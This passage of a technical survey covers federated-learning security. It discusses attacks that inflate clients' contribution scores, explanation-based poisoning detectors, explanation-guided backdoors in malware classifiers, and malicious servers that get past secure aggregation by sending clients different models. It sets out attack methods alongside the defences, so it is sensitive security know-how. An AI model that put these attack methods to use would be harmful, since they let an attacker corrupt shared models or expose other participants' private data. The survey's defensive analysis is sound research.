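Direction-based scores are higher for clients whose updates resemble the combined update, and a client can produce such an update without useful data. The attack in *ACE*, by Xu, Jia and colleagues (2024), predicts the next shared model from the last few. In a simplified version, if a weight has gone from 1.0 to 1.1 to 1.2, the client can guess 1.3 and submit that without training on anything. Xu and colleagues report that the attack deceived five scoring methods, including the federated Shapley value, and that none of six countermeasures stopped it.

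Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, attack scores based on accuracy. Their malicious client has an image generator, which turns a list of numbers $z$ into pictures. In each round, the client asks for pictures of classes that are rare or missing in its own data, and adjusts $z$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = (1 - \cos\theta) + \big|\,\lVert g \rVert - \lVert g^\dagger \rVert\,\big| + \mathrm{CE}$$

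where $g$ is the gradient the pictures produce, $g^\dagger$ is a reference such as the shared model's last change, and $\theta$ is the angle between them. The first two terms make the pictures push the model in a familiar direction and by a normal amount. CE is the ordinary classification loss, which keeps the pictures useful for training. The client then trains on a mixture of these pictures and its real data.

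The researchers simulated ten clients, each with only some of the classes, and let the one with the lowest federated Shapley value attack. On CIFAR-10 with a network called ResNet-18, it rose from rank 10 to rank 2, and its share of the total score went from 5.5% to 16.8%. The shared model's accuracy went from 76.75% to 77.59%. The table gives the attacker's new rank and the change in accuracy for all nine combinations of data and network:

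| Data | ResNet-18 | WRN-28-10 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Rank 2, 76.75% to 77.59% | Rank 6, 70.12% to 77.23% | Rank 4, 71.57% to 69.66% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | Rank 6, 73.11% to 72.23% | Rank 7, 64.45% to 60.07% | Rank 5, 73.19% to 69.62% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | Rank 6, 84.11% to 81.20% | Rank 7, 75.67% to 77.74% | Rank 6, 83.52% to 81.13% |

The rise to second place is the attacker's best result in the nine settings. The attacker reached the top half in only three of them, and in two further comparisons the last-ranked client rose only to fourth. Small changes in rank mean little, because a client that mislabelled its data on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 also rose from tenth to eighth, while accuracy fell by 12 percentage points. Still, the attacker's share of the score increased in all nine settings, and always by more than under any of the cruder attacks.

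In these tests, the server trimmed updates that lay far from the rest. Trimming removed the attacker's update in at most 2% of rounds, and in none on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. Picking one client at random would have caught the attacker in 10% of rounds.

### Did the attacker earn its score?

Using the generator was not clearly cheating, because the client may have brought in useful information from outside. The generator had learned from images of the same kind as the federation's, and it supplied classes that the client lacked. Accuracy rose by 7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with WRN-28-10, and a score that measures added accuracy should arguably rise too.

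Pejo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about one of their own attacks, in which a client fits its update directly to the server's test data. They write that the client "does deserve the elevated score", because its update also improves the model. That seems too generous, because an update fitted to the test data may do much less for new patients, and the federation would be rewarding an improvement that appears mainly on the test data.

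In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the defence fails more clearly in the six of nine settings where accuracy fell. On FashionMNIST with WRN-28-10, the attacker's share rose from zero to 8.9%, while the final model was 4.38 percentage points less accurate than without the attack. The researchers say accuracy was preserved within a narrow margin, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of that size. However, their tables don't include the variation between runs, so some of these rises and falls may be due to chance.

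The client could also achieve part of the gain without outside information. In a simpler version of the attack, it copied the direction and size of a normal update without generating any pictures, and rose from tenth to seventh place with 10.5% of the total score. With the full attack, it reached fourth place with 16.3%.

Whether the rest is fraud depends on what the members agreed to reward. A client with a good generator has contributed some accuracy, if that is what they reward. If they meant to reward access to real patients, the score measures the wrong thing, and the server could have run the same generator itself.

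*Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation*, by Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), describes an attack that inflates the apparent value of a client's data without changing the final model, because it begins only after that model is complete. The attack targets federations that divide each client's data into blocks and measure each block's value by retraining the model without some of them. Suppose the final model is 90% accurate, and honest retraining without one block gives 89%. The block is worth 1 point by leave-one-out. If its owner sabotages the retraining so that accuracy falls to 60%, the block appears to be worth 30 points.

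In tests with three clients in a horizontal federation, this attack raised the attacker's Shapley value by 139% and its leave-one-out score more than 500-fold, from a value close to zero. The attack does not work on the federated Shapley value because computing that value requires no retraining.

Zheng and colleagues also propose a remedy, Truth-Shapley, which bases a client's total on runs in which each client uses either all its data or none. A client then gains only by making the runs it joins more accurate, so sabotage lowers its own score. The attack had no effect on this score in their experiments. Their proof assumes that each client believes its real data are the best it can offer, but a client with a generator may not believe this.

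### Lowering a rival's score

A client can also try to lower a competitor's score. Pejo and colleagues designed an update that minimises another client's score while limiting the immediate damage to the model. It worked best when the clients' data differed, because the attacker could then harm one client without affecting the others as much. But the attacker's own score fell by more than the victim's in every case, and repeating the attack over many rounds damaged the model badly enough that anyone monitoring its performance would notice. The attacker also had to see the other clients' updates and some of the server's test data. These requirements make the attack less of a threat than raising one's own score, at least when the server keeps updates confidential.

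### Scores under secure aggregation

Secure aggregation hides the other clients' updates from such an attacker, but it also stops the server from computing most scores. Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, note that only the client itself can subtract its update from the total and measure the model without it. Leave-one-out then depends on each client reporting its own score, and a selfish client can report any score it wants.

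The proposed Everybody-Else score uses only the reports of the other clients. Each client reports how much the others' updates add to a model that already includes its own update, and how much they add to the starting model. In the three-hospital example, A's update alone takes the model to 60% and all three updates together take it to 80%, so A's first number is 20. The updates from B and C take the starting model from 50% to 80%, so A's second number is 30. B's numbers are the same, and C's are 10 and 10.

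Each hospital's score is proportional to the sum of the numbers the other two report. That sum is 70 for A, 70 for B and 100 for C, or 29%, 29% and 42% of the total. The Shapley value would give them 17%, 17% and 67%. The new score is much less sensitive to differences between clients, and it gives some credit even to a client that contributes nothing. Still, in experiments on medical images and CIFAR-10, Jaramillo Velez and colleagues found that it matched Shapley rankings better than leave-one-out did.

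The protection covers only direct manipulation. A's reports affect B's and C's scores, though not A's own, and each score is a share of the same total. If A falsely reports that B and C each contributed zero, B's sum falls to 20 and C's to 50, which raises A's share from 29% to 50%.

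## Can explanations reveal who is malicious?

If poisoning changes what a model relies on, an explanation might reveal the change. The simplest check is to look at heatmaps by eye. Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, with a model that classifies small pictures of clothing. They trained it once with ten honest clients and once with nine honest clients and a malicious one, which tried to make the model misclassify a chosen picture (in their main example, a particular sandal as a sneaker). They then explained how both models classified one such picture, using methods including Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and plain saliency maps. The heatmaps looked almost identical, although the attacker had trained one model to get the picture wrong.

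Bhagoji and colleagues took the similarity between the honest and malicious models' heatmaps as a sign that explanation methods are fragile. But both sets of heatmaps may have been accurate, because a heatmap shows which parts of a picture a model relies on, not which label it gives. Two models can both rely on a sandal's straps and still label it differently. Bhagoji and colleagues showed only one picture and did not measure how similar the heatmaps were, so a numerical comparison might have found a difference. But an inspector in a real federation would have no honest model to compare with and wouldn't know which picture to explain. If a backdoor needs a trigger, the heatmaps of pictures without it may look normal.

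Four of the 37 studies that Lopez-Ramos and colleagues reviewed used explanations as a safeguard. One combined a classifier with heatmaps to find backdoor triggers in clients' data. Another tracked how the importance of each feature in misclassified records changed over time, and a third traced bad decisions to the clients responsible so that the server could exclude those clients. The fourth hid the pixels with the highest Shapley attributions before training to hinder attacks that use generative models, but did not measure how much this helped.

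Only one study in the review measured how federation changes explanations, using a model of taxi journey times. Clients' local models ranked the features differently, but the combined attributions stayed consistent with those of a centrally trained model. A server therefore cannot treat an unusual ranking as proof of tampering.

### Comparing clients' attributions

Singh, Roy and So (2025), in *Zero-Trust Agentic Federated Learning for Secure IIoT Defense Systems*, designed a detector for industrial devices that jointly train a model to recognise cyberattacks. The server computes the attributions itself, since clients could falsify them. In each round, it takes every client's model, runs a Shapley method on a shared set of validation records, and obtains a vector $\phi_i$ with the importance of each of 40 features. It then calculates a stability score:

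$$s_i = 1 - \frac{\lVert \phi_i - \phi_{\mathrm{ref}} \rVert}{\lVert \phi_{\mathrm{ref}} \rVert + \epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The paper does not define the reference $\phi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, but its analysis suggests it comes from the previous round's model. If the reference is (3, 4), which has length 5, a client with attributions of (3, 3.5) differs by 0.5 and scores 0.9. A client with (0, 4) differs by 3 and scores 0.4.

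The server drops clients that score more than two standard deviations below the mean. It averages the rest, giving more weight to clients with higher stability, higher validation accuracy and more records.

The researchers simulated 100 devices, each with three random classes of network traffic, and tested attacks that used flipped labels, manipulated gradients and backdoors. Malicious devices had a mean stability of 0.42, and honest ones 0.89. When 30% of the devices flipped labels, the model was 93.2% accurate, compared with 67.8% with plain averaging and 90.1% with FLAME, the best of the existing defences they tried.

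The cutoff can miss malicious devices even though they average 0.42 and honest devices average 0.89. Suppose 30 of 100 devices are malicious and every device has its group's average score. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.22, which puts the cutoff at about 0.32, so all 30 malicious devices pass. Low scores pull down the mean and widen the spread, so the cutoff misses the average malicious device once 20% or more of the devices are malicious. The paper's proof avoids this by using the spread among honest devices alone, but a server could calculate that only if it already knew which devices were honest.

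The high accuracy at 30% may therefore come from the weighting, which also depends on validation accuracy. Another safeguard restores the previous model if accuracy drops sharply. The experiments do not separate the effect of the attributions from that of these two checks.

### Scoring clients by what they add

Another approach is to drop clients whose models don't help. *FedSV* (Otmani, El-Azouzi and Labatut, 2025) estimates every client's Shapley value in each round. (FedSV also stands for the federated Shapley value, which is a scoring rule, not a defence.) The server adds the clients' models to the average one at a time in a random order, and uses test data to measure how much each one helps. It then repeats this in reverse order, so that clients added early are now added late, which makes the estimate steadier. After blending the scores with those from earlier rounds, the server looks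 for the best way to split the clients into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, and only the high-scoring group contributes to the shared model.

The published results cover 20 clients that classify handwritten digits, each with data for only three of the ten digits. The malicious clients reversed the sign of every weight in their models. Even when half the clients were malicious, accuracy stayed close to its level without an attack, while Multi-Krum failed. The method doesn't need an honest majority because it judges clients by how well they perform on test data, not by how closely they resemble one another.

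Otmani and colleagues do not report how many honest clients their method excluded, but it probably excludes some in every round. Their rule includes a penalty for splitting the clients into two groups, but they set it to zero, and two groups always fit the scores at least as well as one. Suppose three honest clients score 4, 6 and 7. The squared distances from the group mean add up to 4.7 if all three are in one group but only 0.5 if the 4 is on its own, so the server drops that client even though nobody has attacked.

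Reversed signs are also easy to detect with Shapley values, because they ruin a model's accuracy. A backdoored model performs well on ordinary test data, so there is no obvious reason for its Shapley value to be low. The paper describes the results for backdoors as similar but does not show them. It assumes attackers know the aggregation rule, but reversing signs doesn't use that knowledge. A better-informed client could try to inflate its score.

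### Tracing an error back to clients

A server can also wait until someone notices a suspicious error and then look for the clients that caused it. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this called FLForensics, which resembles an influence function but measures the influence of clients instead of training records.

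During training, the server stores the shared model and every client's update in every tenth round. Suppose that the finished model later gives a picture $x$ the wrong label $y$. The influence of client $i$ on that error is

$$s_i = -\sum_t \alpha_t\, \nabla \ell(x, y; w_t) \cdot g_t^{(i)}$$

where the sum covers the stored rounds in which the client took part. The loss $\ell$ treats $y$ as if it were the right answer, $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate, and $g_t^{(i)}$ is the client's update, scaled to length 1. A positive score means that the client's updates made the wrong answer more likely. If the gradient in one round is (−2, 1) and the learning rate is 1, an update of (0.6, −0.8) scores 2 and an update of (0, 1) scores −1.

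An honest client can also score highly if it has many pictures that really belong to class $y$, because its updates make the model more likely to predict $y$ for any picture. The server therefore calculates a second score, $s_i'$, using random noise in place of $x$. Such a client tends to score highly on both, while a malicious client scores highly only on the first because its attack affects only the chosen inputs.

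The server then groups clients with similar pairs of scores and treats a group as suspicious if its average $s_i$ is positive. For each suspicious group, it divides the average second score by the average first score, and labels the group malicious if the result is no higher than the same ratio for all suspicious groups combined. Suppose one suspicious group averages 0.8 on the first score and 0.1 on the second, and another of the same size averages 0.5 and 0.9. Their ratios are 0.125 and 1.8, and the combined ratio is 1.0/1.3, or about 0.77, so the server labels only the first group malicious.

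Jia and colleagues tested the method on four image datasets and one dataset of tweets, with 20% of clients malicious. Two of the three attacks used triggers, and the third mislabelled unusual inputs, such as unripe bananas labelled as cucumbers. Across the 15 combinations of dataset and attack, the server wrongly accused at most 3.8% of honest clients and missed at most 12.5% of malicious ones. With the first score alone, it wrongly accused at least 10% of honest clients in 13 of the 15 combinations.

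The accusations helped even when they missed some malicious clients. In one test on CIFAR-10, the server missed 10% of them, but retraining without the accused clients still cut the attack's success rate from 17.4% to 5.6%.

However, the method always accuses someone if any group is suspicious, because at least one group's ratio must be at or below the combined ratio. An ordinary mistake by the model could therefore lead the server to accuse innocent clients. To prevent this, Jia and colleagues suggest first checking whether an attack caused the error. Their check correctly classified 96% of errors caused by an attack and 98% of ordinary errors. FLForensics does not work against untargeted poisoning, which causes errors on ordinary inputs.

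Storing the updates took 15 gigabytes for a small CIFAR-10 network with 100 clients and 150 stored rounds. For a model with a billion weights, the same number of updates would take about 60 terabytes at four bytes per weight. The method also assumes an honest server. Anyone who later breaks into that server could try to reconstruct clients' data from the stored updates.

| Detector | Honest clients wrongly flagged | Malicious clients missed | What the server needs | Did the attackers adapt? |
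|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | 8.2% when each client has only one class | No rate given | Every client's model and validation records | Yes, by keeping their attributions normal |
| Otmani and colleagues | No rate given | No rate given | Every client's model and labelled test data | Not in the results shown |
| Jia and colleagues | 0% to 3.8% | 0% to 12.5% | Stored models and updates, and an input that the attack affects | Yes, by attacking less often or changing the trigger |

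All three need to see each client's update separately, which secure aggregation prevents.

### Honest clients that stand out

A false alarm can exclude an honest client with unusual data. In the system of Singh and colleagues, each device has a trust score between 0 and 1, and the server halves it whenever the detector flags the device. Even a perfect score falls to 0.5, below the minimum of 0.6, and the device must pass five integrity checks before it can rejoin. At a false-alarm rate of 8.2%, this would happen to about six of 70 honest devices in a single round.

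Excluding unusual clients can also harm the model. When Otmani and colleagues tested Multi-Krum, it did worse when 20% of clients were malicious than when 40% were. In the 20% test, the malicious clients held about half the examples of the digits 0, 1 and 2. The honest clients with those digits looked so different from the rest that Multi-Krum never selected them, so the model had no good examples of those digits to learn from.

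Explanations may help separate unusual clients from malicious ones. Rodríguez-Barroso, Luzón and Herrera (2024), in *RAB²-DEF*, argue that a client with skewed data may have an inaccurate model that still relies on the right parts of an image. In their example of a handwritten zero, the heatmap from such a client followed the digit's outline, while those from malicious clients were scattered across the picture. Their server explains each client's model on its own test images, compares the explanations by cosine similarity, and drops the clients whose explanations differ most from the others'.

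The experiments used digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, with what appear to be five malicious clients and five honest clients with skewed data in each round. On average, the server dropped 4.2 to 5.0 malicious clients per round and at most 0.31 honest clients with skewed data. An earlier defence based on accuracy dropped 0.25 to 1.72 of those honest clients. This is good evidence that explanations can reveal something that accuracy does not.

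However, the outline of a zero matters to every client, whereas ten hospitals that treat a rare disease may have good reason to rely on features that the other 90 ignore. Comparing explanations could then make those ten hospitals look more suspicious. The attacks in these tests also did not try to imitate normal explanations.

False alarms matter even more when malicious clients are rare. If 0.1% of 10,000 phones are malicious, a detector with a 3.8% false-positive rate flags about 380 honest phones and at most ten malicious ones. Leaving 380 honest phones out of a round does little harm, but a flag would be weak grounds for expelling a client. Jia and colleagues tested only federations in which at least 10% of clients were malicious, because they consider attacks by fewer clients ineffective.

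### Attackers that know about the detector

A malicious client could adapt the method that Heo and colleagues used to falsify heatmaps, and keep its attributions normal while it poisons the model. Singh and colleagues tested an attacker that minimises its own poisoning loss under the constraint

$$\lVert \phi(\tilde\theta) - \phi(\theta^{t-1}) \rVert < \tau$$

where $\tilde\theta$ is the poisoned model, $\theta^{t-1}$ is the previous shared model and $\tau$ is the largest change in attributions that the attacker allows itself. The constraint reduced the loss of accuracy from 32.1% to 12.3%. They conclude that an attacker cannot do much damage without changing which features matter.

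This conclusion applies to attacks that lower accuracy. A backdoor may barely change the attributions of validation records that lack its trigger, and the researchers give no backdoor success rate for the constrained attacker.

Patient or colluding attackers can also evade the detector. The detector missed very small changes made in each round, which reduced accuracy by 7.3% after 50 rounds. In preliminary tests, adding up the changes in attributions over time revealed such attacks within about 20 rounds but also caused more false alarms. When 40% of devices were malicious, they could shift what counted as normal, and accuracy fell to 78.4%.

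Attackers could evade FLForensics more easily by poisoning less often, but this weakened the attack. On CIFAR-10, when malicious clients attacked in every round, the attack success rate was 68.2% and the server caught them all. When they attacked in each round with probability one half, the success rate fell to 54.5% and the server missed 10% of them. With probability one fifth, the success rate fell to 20% and the server missed 35%. When the trigger was only four pixels, the server missed every malicious client, but the attack almost never succeeded.

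Jia and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to choose between being effective and staying hidden. But none of their adaptive attackers tried to manipulate the second score. A malicious client could also train on noise labelled $y$, which might make it look like an honest client with many pictures of class $y$.

### Explanations that help the attacker

Explanations can also show an attacker which features would make a good trigger. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this on classifiers for Windows programs, PDFs and Android apps. Security companies often train such classifiers partly on files from outside contributors, so an attacker can add files to the training data.

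The attacker adds up the attributions for many files to find the features that most strongly suggest a file is harmless. It chooses a combination of values for those features, adds it to harmless files and submits the files for training. The files are correctly labelled, so checking the labels does not expose the attack. The classifier learns to associate the combination with harmless files, so the attacker can hide malware by adding the same combination to it.

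Nguyen, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *XRAND*, propose a defence for cloud services that return an explanation with every prediction. It relies on local differential privacy, which here limits how much the released ranking of features can reveal about the true one. The service first ranks the features by their total attributions over its own training data. Each of the top $k$ features then either keeps its place or swaps with one of the $\tau$ features ranked just below the top $k$. Swaps that make the explanation less accurate are less likely. A feature keeps its place with probability

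$$p = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + \tau - 1}$$

where a stricter privacy guarantee requires a smaller $\beta$. When a user submits a file, the service changes its attributions as little as possible to fit the new order. It draws the swaps only once, so averaging repeated answers does not remove the noise.

With 1% of the training files poisoned, the defence cut the attack's success rate from 77.8% to 10.2% on one malware classifier, at a total $\varepsilon$ of 1. Nguyen and colleagues report that the explanations remained about as faithful as the originals, measured by how much the prediction changed when they erased the 20% of features each explanation ranked highest.

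That measure probably understates how much the privacy protection degrades the explanations. The test used $k = 10$ and $\tau = 50$, so if the ten most important features overall share the privacy budget equally, each keeps its place at most about 2% of the time, and nearly all of them are swapped out. But the measure erases 20% of the classifier's 2,351 features, or about 470. The swaps all take place among the top 60, so it would erase mostly the same features with or without them. In the paper's example of a single file, fewer than ten attributions changed noticeably, but a user who reads only the top few features might miss the ones that mattered most.

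XRAND cannot stop a client in a horizontal federation, because the client already has the model. It might be more useful in vertical federation, but Nguyen and colleagues tested it only on malware classifiers in the cloud.

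## Can one system withstand both adversaries?

Suppose three clients each send the server a single number. In one round they send 1, 1 and 51, and in another 17, 18 and 18. Both sets add up to 53, so a server that uses secure aggregation sees the same total each time and cannot tell that one client sent an extreme value in the first round. The median is 1 in the first round and 18 in the second, so the server cannot calculate it from the total alone.

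Detectors that use explanations also examine each client separately, so they fail for the same reason. The server could still explain the combined model after each round. A sudden change in the heatmaps might show that something had gone wrong, but not which client was responsible.

*Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) describes a conflict between privacy, which requires hiding each client's contribution, and security, which requires comparing the contributions. In *Achieving security and privacy in federated learning systems* (2021), Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues called achieving both at once an open problem. Newer systems partly solve this problem, but each needs extra assumptions about the server, the clients or the hardware.

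Differential privacy also conflicts with robust aggregation, though less severely. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) points out that clipping and noise change the statistics that a robust rule uses to spot bad updates, and that the robust rule changes how much noise privacy requires. Suppose 1,001 clients each send a number between 0 and 20. Replacing one client's number can move the average by at most 0.02. But if 501 clients send 0 and 500 send 20, a single client that switches from 0 to 20 moves the median from 0 to 20, so the median needs about a thousand times as much noise as the average. A trimmed mean that discards 100 values at each end can move by at most 0.025, so it needs only about 25% more noise than the average. The paper's framework combines a trimmed mean with clipping and noise.

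### When the server is malicious

Much of this research assumes that the server follows the protocol. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues argue that a rational operator has no interest in damaging its own model, but such an operator could still spy on participants. It could tamper with the model for one round, collect the data it wants and then return to the genuine version.

*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed that a malicious server can get round secure aggregation without breaking the cryptography. Clients compute their updates from the model the server sends them, so the server partly controls what goes into the total. It sends the genuine model to the client it wants to spy on, and sends everyone else a version that produces a zero update whatever their data. The total then equals the target's update. If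 that update is 7 and there are two other clients, the server receives 0 + 0 + 7 = 7. The attack works with any number of clients, and would work even if a trusted outsider computed the total.

In a subtler version, the server changes the target's model so that a few weights, perhaps two among millions, react only if the client's batch has a chosen property, such as containing a particular record. The other clients' models produce zeros for those weights and otherwise behave normally.

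The cryptographic definition of security against malicious parties does not cover this attack if the protocol computes only a sum. The definition allows the adversary to choose its own input but assumes the adversary can't influence the honest parties' inputs. In federated learning, the server influences those inputs in every round.

Clients could stop the attack by checking that they all received the same model, for instance by comparing short digests. This check doesn't help if the server sends everyone the same tampered model. Shi and colleagues describe attacks in which the server adds components to the model that separate the records in a batch, so that it can recover individual records from the combined update. Researchers have tested such attacks on batches of up to 256 ImageNet photographs.

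A malicious server can also fill a round with fake clients. If it controls 999 of 1,000 clients, it can subtract their updates from the total to recover the only real client's update. Fake clients also weaken differential privacy when each client is supposed to add a share of the noise. If the 999 fake clients add none, the real client's update is protected only by its own share, about 1/32 of the noise it would need alone.

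Cryptographic checks can prevent some of this. In the malicious-server version of *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data*, the server commits to one list of the clients' keys, and clients check the keys they receive against that list. Signed messages record which clients are still taking part. Without these records, a server could tell some clients that hospital C had dropped out and others that it was still active, and so obtain both of the masks that hide C's data. The protocol assumes the initial setup is honest. Its checks cover only keys and participation, so a server could pass them and still send out a tampered model.

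### Clients that poison in order to spy

A malicious client can corrupt the shared model to learn about other clients' data. Shi and colleagues describe one such attack, by Wei and others, in which the client makes the shared model worse at recognising one class, such as one type of tumour. Honest clients with records of that class then produce unusually large gradients as training corrects the errors, and these gradients stand out in the next combined update. The attacker applies gradient matching to the resulting change in the shared model to reconstruct a record.

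The attacker keeps its update close to the most recent combined one to get past robust aggregation. The researchers tested the attack on three image datasets with batches of 8 to 32. They consider a malicious client more realistic than a malicious server, because operators usually guard their servers heavily. Shi and colleagues report that every test of a malicious attack in their survey used IID data, so it is unclear how well this one works when clients' data differ.

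Poisoning can therefore threaten privacy as well as accuracy. Secure aggregation does not stop the attack, because the attacker needs only the combined update, which every client can work out from successive models.

### Using explanations to find a tampered layer

Clients can also inspect the model they receive. Nandi, Batista and colleagues (2025), in *Nosy Layers, Noisy Fixes*, designed a defence called DRArmor that runs on the client and uses explanation methods to look for layers added by the server. They tested it against LoKI, an attack that can recover 76% to 86% of clients' training data in a single round despite secure aggregation. (They describe their server as following the protocol, but because it alters the model, it is malicious under the standard definition.)

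A layer added to capture records should contribute little to the prediction but have large gradients. DRArmor measures each layer's contribution, or relevance $R^{(l)}$, by working backwards from the prediction, and compares it with the gradient of the layer's output with respect to the input:

$$D^{(l)} = \frac{\lVert \nabla_x f^{(l)} \rVert}{\lVert R^{(l)} \rVert}$$

A layer with a gradient of size 1 and a relevance of 4 scores 0.25, while one with a gradient of size 3 and a relevance of 0.5 scores 6. The client flags layers whose score exceeds a threshold. It can then remove those layers, add noise to their gradients, or average the gradients in blocks, a method called pixelation.

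They simulated 200 clients and put three tampered layers at the start of each model. The last two columns compare the accuracy of a normal model with that of a protected one that used noise and pixelation:

| Data | Tampered layers found | Normal layers wrongly flagged | Normal accuracy | Protected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.0% | 1.1% | 92.4% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.3% | 7.6% | 90.2% | 86.8% |
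| CIFAR-100 | 92.6% | 9.0% | 89.4% | 84.3% |
| Cats and dogs | 84.2% | 14.1% | 98.1% | 92.3% |
| ImageNet | 74.6% | 19.8% | 87.3% | 79.1% |

Detection was weakest on ImageNet, the most complex of these datasets. When the tampered layers were deeper in the ImageNet model, the client wrongly flagged 31.6% of the normal layers.

In a separate comparison on CIFAR-100, the share of images leaked fell from 74.8% to 12.2%, and accuracy fell from 92.5% to 86.7%. Adding Gaussian noise to the whole model left more images leaked (19.5%) and reduced accuracy further, to 82.1%. The faster of the two explanation methods increased running time by 15% to 25%.

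Nandi and colleagues did not test a server that knows about the detector. Such a server could try to make its added layers matter to the prediction, which would raise their relevance and lower their scores. They argue that a missed layer exposes only that layer's gradients, but those gradients may be enough for the attacker. DRArmor also can't help the target of the simplest attack by Pasquini and colleagues, because the target receives the genuine model. The other clients would be more likely to notice the attack, since their training would produce an update of exactly zero.

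### Proving that a hidden update is small

A client can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince the server that its update is within an allowed range without revealing anything else about the update. With a limit of 20, the client that sent 51 can't produce a valid proof, so the server excludes its update. But a malicious client can still send 20, which raises the average to 7.3 if the other two clients each send 1.

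*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) adds such proofs to secure aggregation. Each client encrypts its update, and the server adds up the encrypted updates. A second, much smaller secure aggregation adds up the keys, which lets the server decrypt the total but nothing else. Clients also prove that they carried out the main steps correctly, so malicious clients can change the total only by misreporting their inputs within the allowed range.

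Armadillo takes three rounds of messages per aggregation, however many clients there are. ACORN-robust, the closest earlier system, takes 9 to 13 rounds for 1,000 clients, and in each round the server has to wait for slow phones. Armadillo needs about 1.6 times as much computation on each client as ACORN-robust but less on the server. Some other systems abort when they detect a bad message, which would let a malicious client keep halting the training.

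Armadillo's privacy proof covers an honest-but-curious server that colludes with some malicious clients. Its guarantee of a correct total also assumes that the server follows the protocol. In their experiments, Ma and colleagues assume that at most 5% of clients are corrupt and at most 5% drop out. They note that some rival systems are presented as private against a malicious server but lack a security proof that covers their input checks.

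Like any other limit on update size, the proofs can contain untargeted poisoning in a large federation but may do little against backdoors.

### Comparing updates without revealing them

To reject an update of 20 when everyone else sends 1, a system has to compare the updates while they stay hidden. For example, each client can split its update into two random pieces and give one to each of two servers. The number 51 might become 730 and 321, which add up to 51 if numbers return to 0 at 1,000. Neither piece reveals anything on its own, but the servers can run a joint protocol that reveals only the median. Addition is easy in such a protocol because each server adds up its own pieces, but comparisons take much more work.

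The servers must not collude, since together they could reconstruct every update. Ma and colleagues consider this hard to guarantee in practice, because a single organisation could rarely isolate its own servers from one another, and using outside servers adds work and operational risk.

*SLVR* (2025) also divides data among several computers. Each client contributes some validation records in hidden form, and the computers jointly score how well each client's update performs on the other clients' records. Attribution-based detectors could in principle work the same way, but they would also have to compute gradients or many extra predictions under the protocol.

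Encryption can reduce the need for several servers. *PRoVeFL* (2026) proposes running various robust rules and verifying the server's result with fully homomorphic encryption, which allows any calculation on encrypted data. It criticises earlier combined defences as resource-intensive, dependent on weaker trust assumptions or limited to simple checks such as clipping. *VFEFL* (2025) uses functional encryption, in which a key reveals only a particular function of the encrypted data. It assumes an honest-but-curious server and at least two honest clients.

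All these systems have to convert decimals to whole numbers. *FORTA* (2025) explains that a small range of whole numbers can cause overflow and rounding errors, while a larger range increases overhead.

A server could also exclude honest clients and claim that they were outliers. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) therefore aims to certify both the choice of outliers and the final result, and examines whether this can be done in a practical running time. Verification can also help against tampered models, but Pasquini and colleagues note that it achieves little if the server alone computes the new model. Clients would have to compute it themselves from the verified total.

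The result of a robust rule can expose a client's data even when the comparisons are hidden. Krum selects a single client's update, so even a perfectly secure version reveals that whole update to anyone who sees the result. The server may not know which client sent it, but can still try to reconstruct the records used to compute it. The median is less revealing because the middle value for each weight can come from a different client. Multi-Krum gives each client some protection by averaging several updates.

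### Smaller groups and trusted hardware

A compromise with less overhead is to divide clients into groups, use secure aggregation within each group, and apply a robust rule to the group totals. Suppose nine clients form three groups of three. Eight clients send 1 and one sends 51, so the group totals are 3, 3 and 53. The median total is 3, so the extreme update has no effect. However, the two honest clients in the same group as the extreme update also lose their influence.

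Larger groups hide each client better but are more likely to contain a malicious one. Suppose 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server forms groups at random. A group of ten has only a 33% chance of having no malicious clients, so most groups will probably contain at least one, and the median across groups may fail. With groups of five, the chance is 58%, so the median will usually come from a group with no malicious clients. But each client is hidden among only five, and four colluding members could work out the fifth's update.

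*CQSA* (2026) proposes grouping with quantum secure aggregation. *Information-Theoretically Secure Aggregation for Lightweight Federated Learning* (2026) combines groups with voting. Each device reports only whether a weight should go up or down, and a protocol finds the majority in each group without revealing individual votes. A device that wants a change of 51 has no more influence than one that wants a change of 1. The disadvantage is that training no longer uses the size of each change.

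Trusted hardware avoids calculating on hidden data. A sealed-off area of the server's processor can decrypt every update, run any robust rule or explanation-based detector, and release only the result. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) mentions robust methods designed for Intel's SGX, one such technology. But clients have to trust the hardware and its manufacturer, and a flaw could expose every update.

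The hardware can also prevent the server from sending different models to different clients. In Gboard's newer system, all training happens inside the hardware, and phones receive no intermediate models. A malicious phone can still upload false examples, so the training program needs its own protection against poisoning.

| Approach | Main assumption | Main cost | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
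| Proofs of update size, as in Armadillo | The server follows the protocol | Extra computation on each client | Poisoning within the limit |
| Robust rules on divided data | The servers do not collude | Many comparisons on hidden numbers | Poisoning that the rule misses, and leaks from its result |
| Robust rules on group totals | Most groups have no malicious client | Less privacy for each client | Poisoning within the normal spread of group totals |
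| Trusted hardware | The hardware is secure | Specialised processors | Poisoning that the program misses |

### A worked case: xFedAlign

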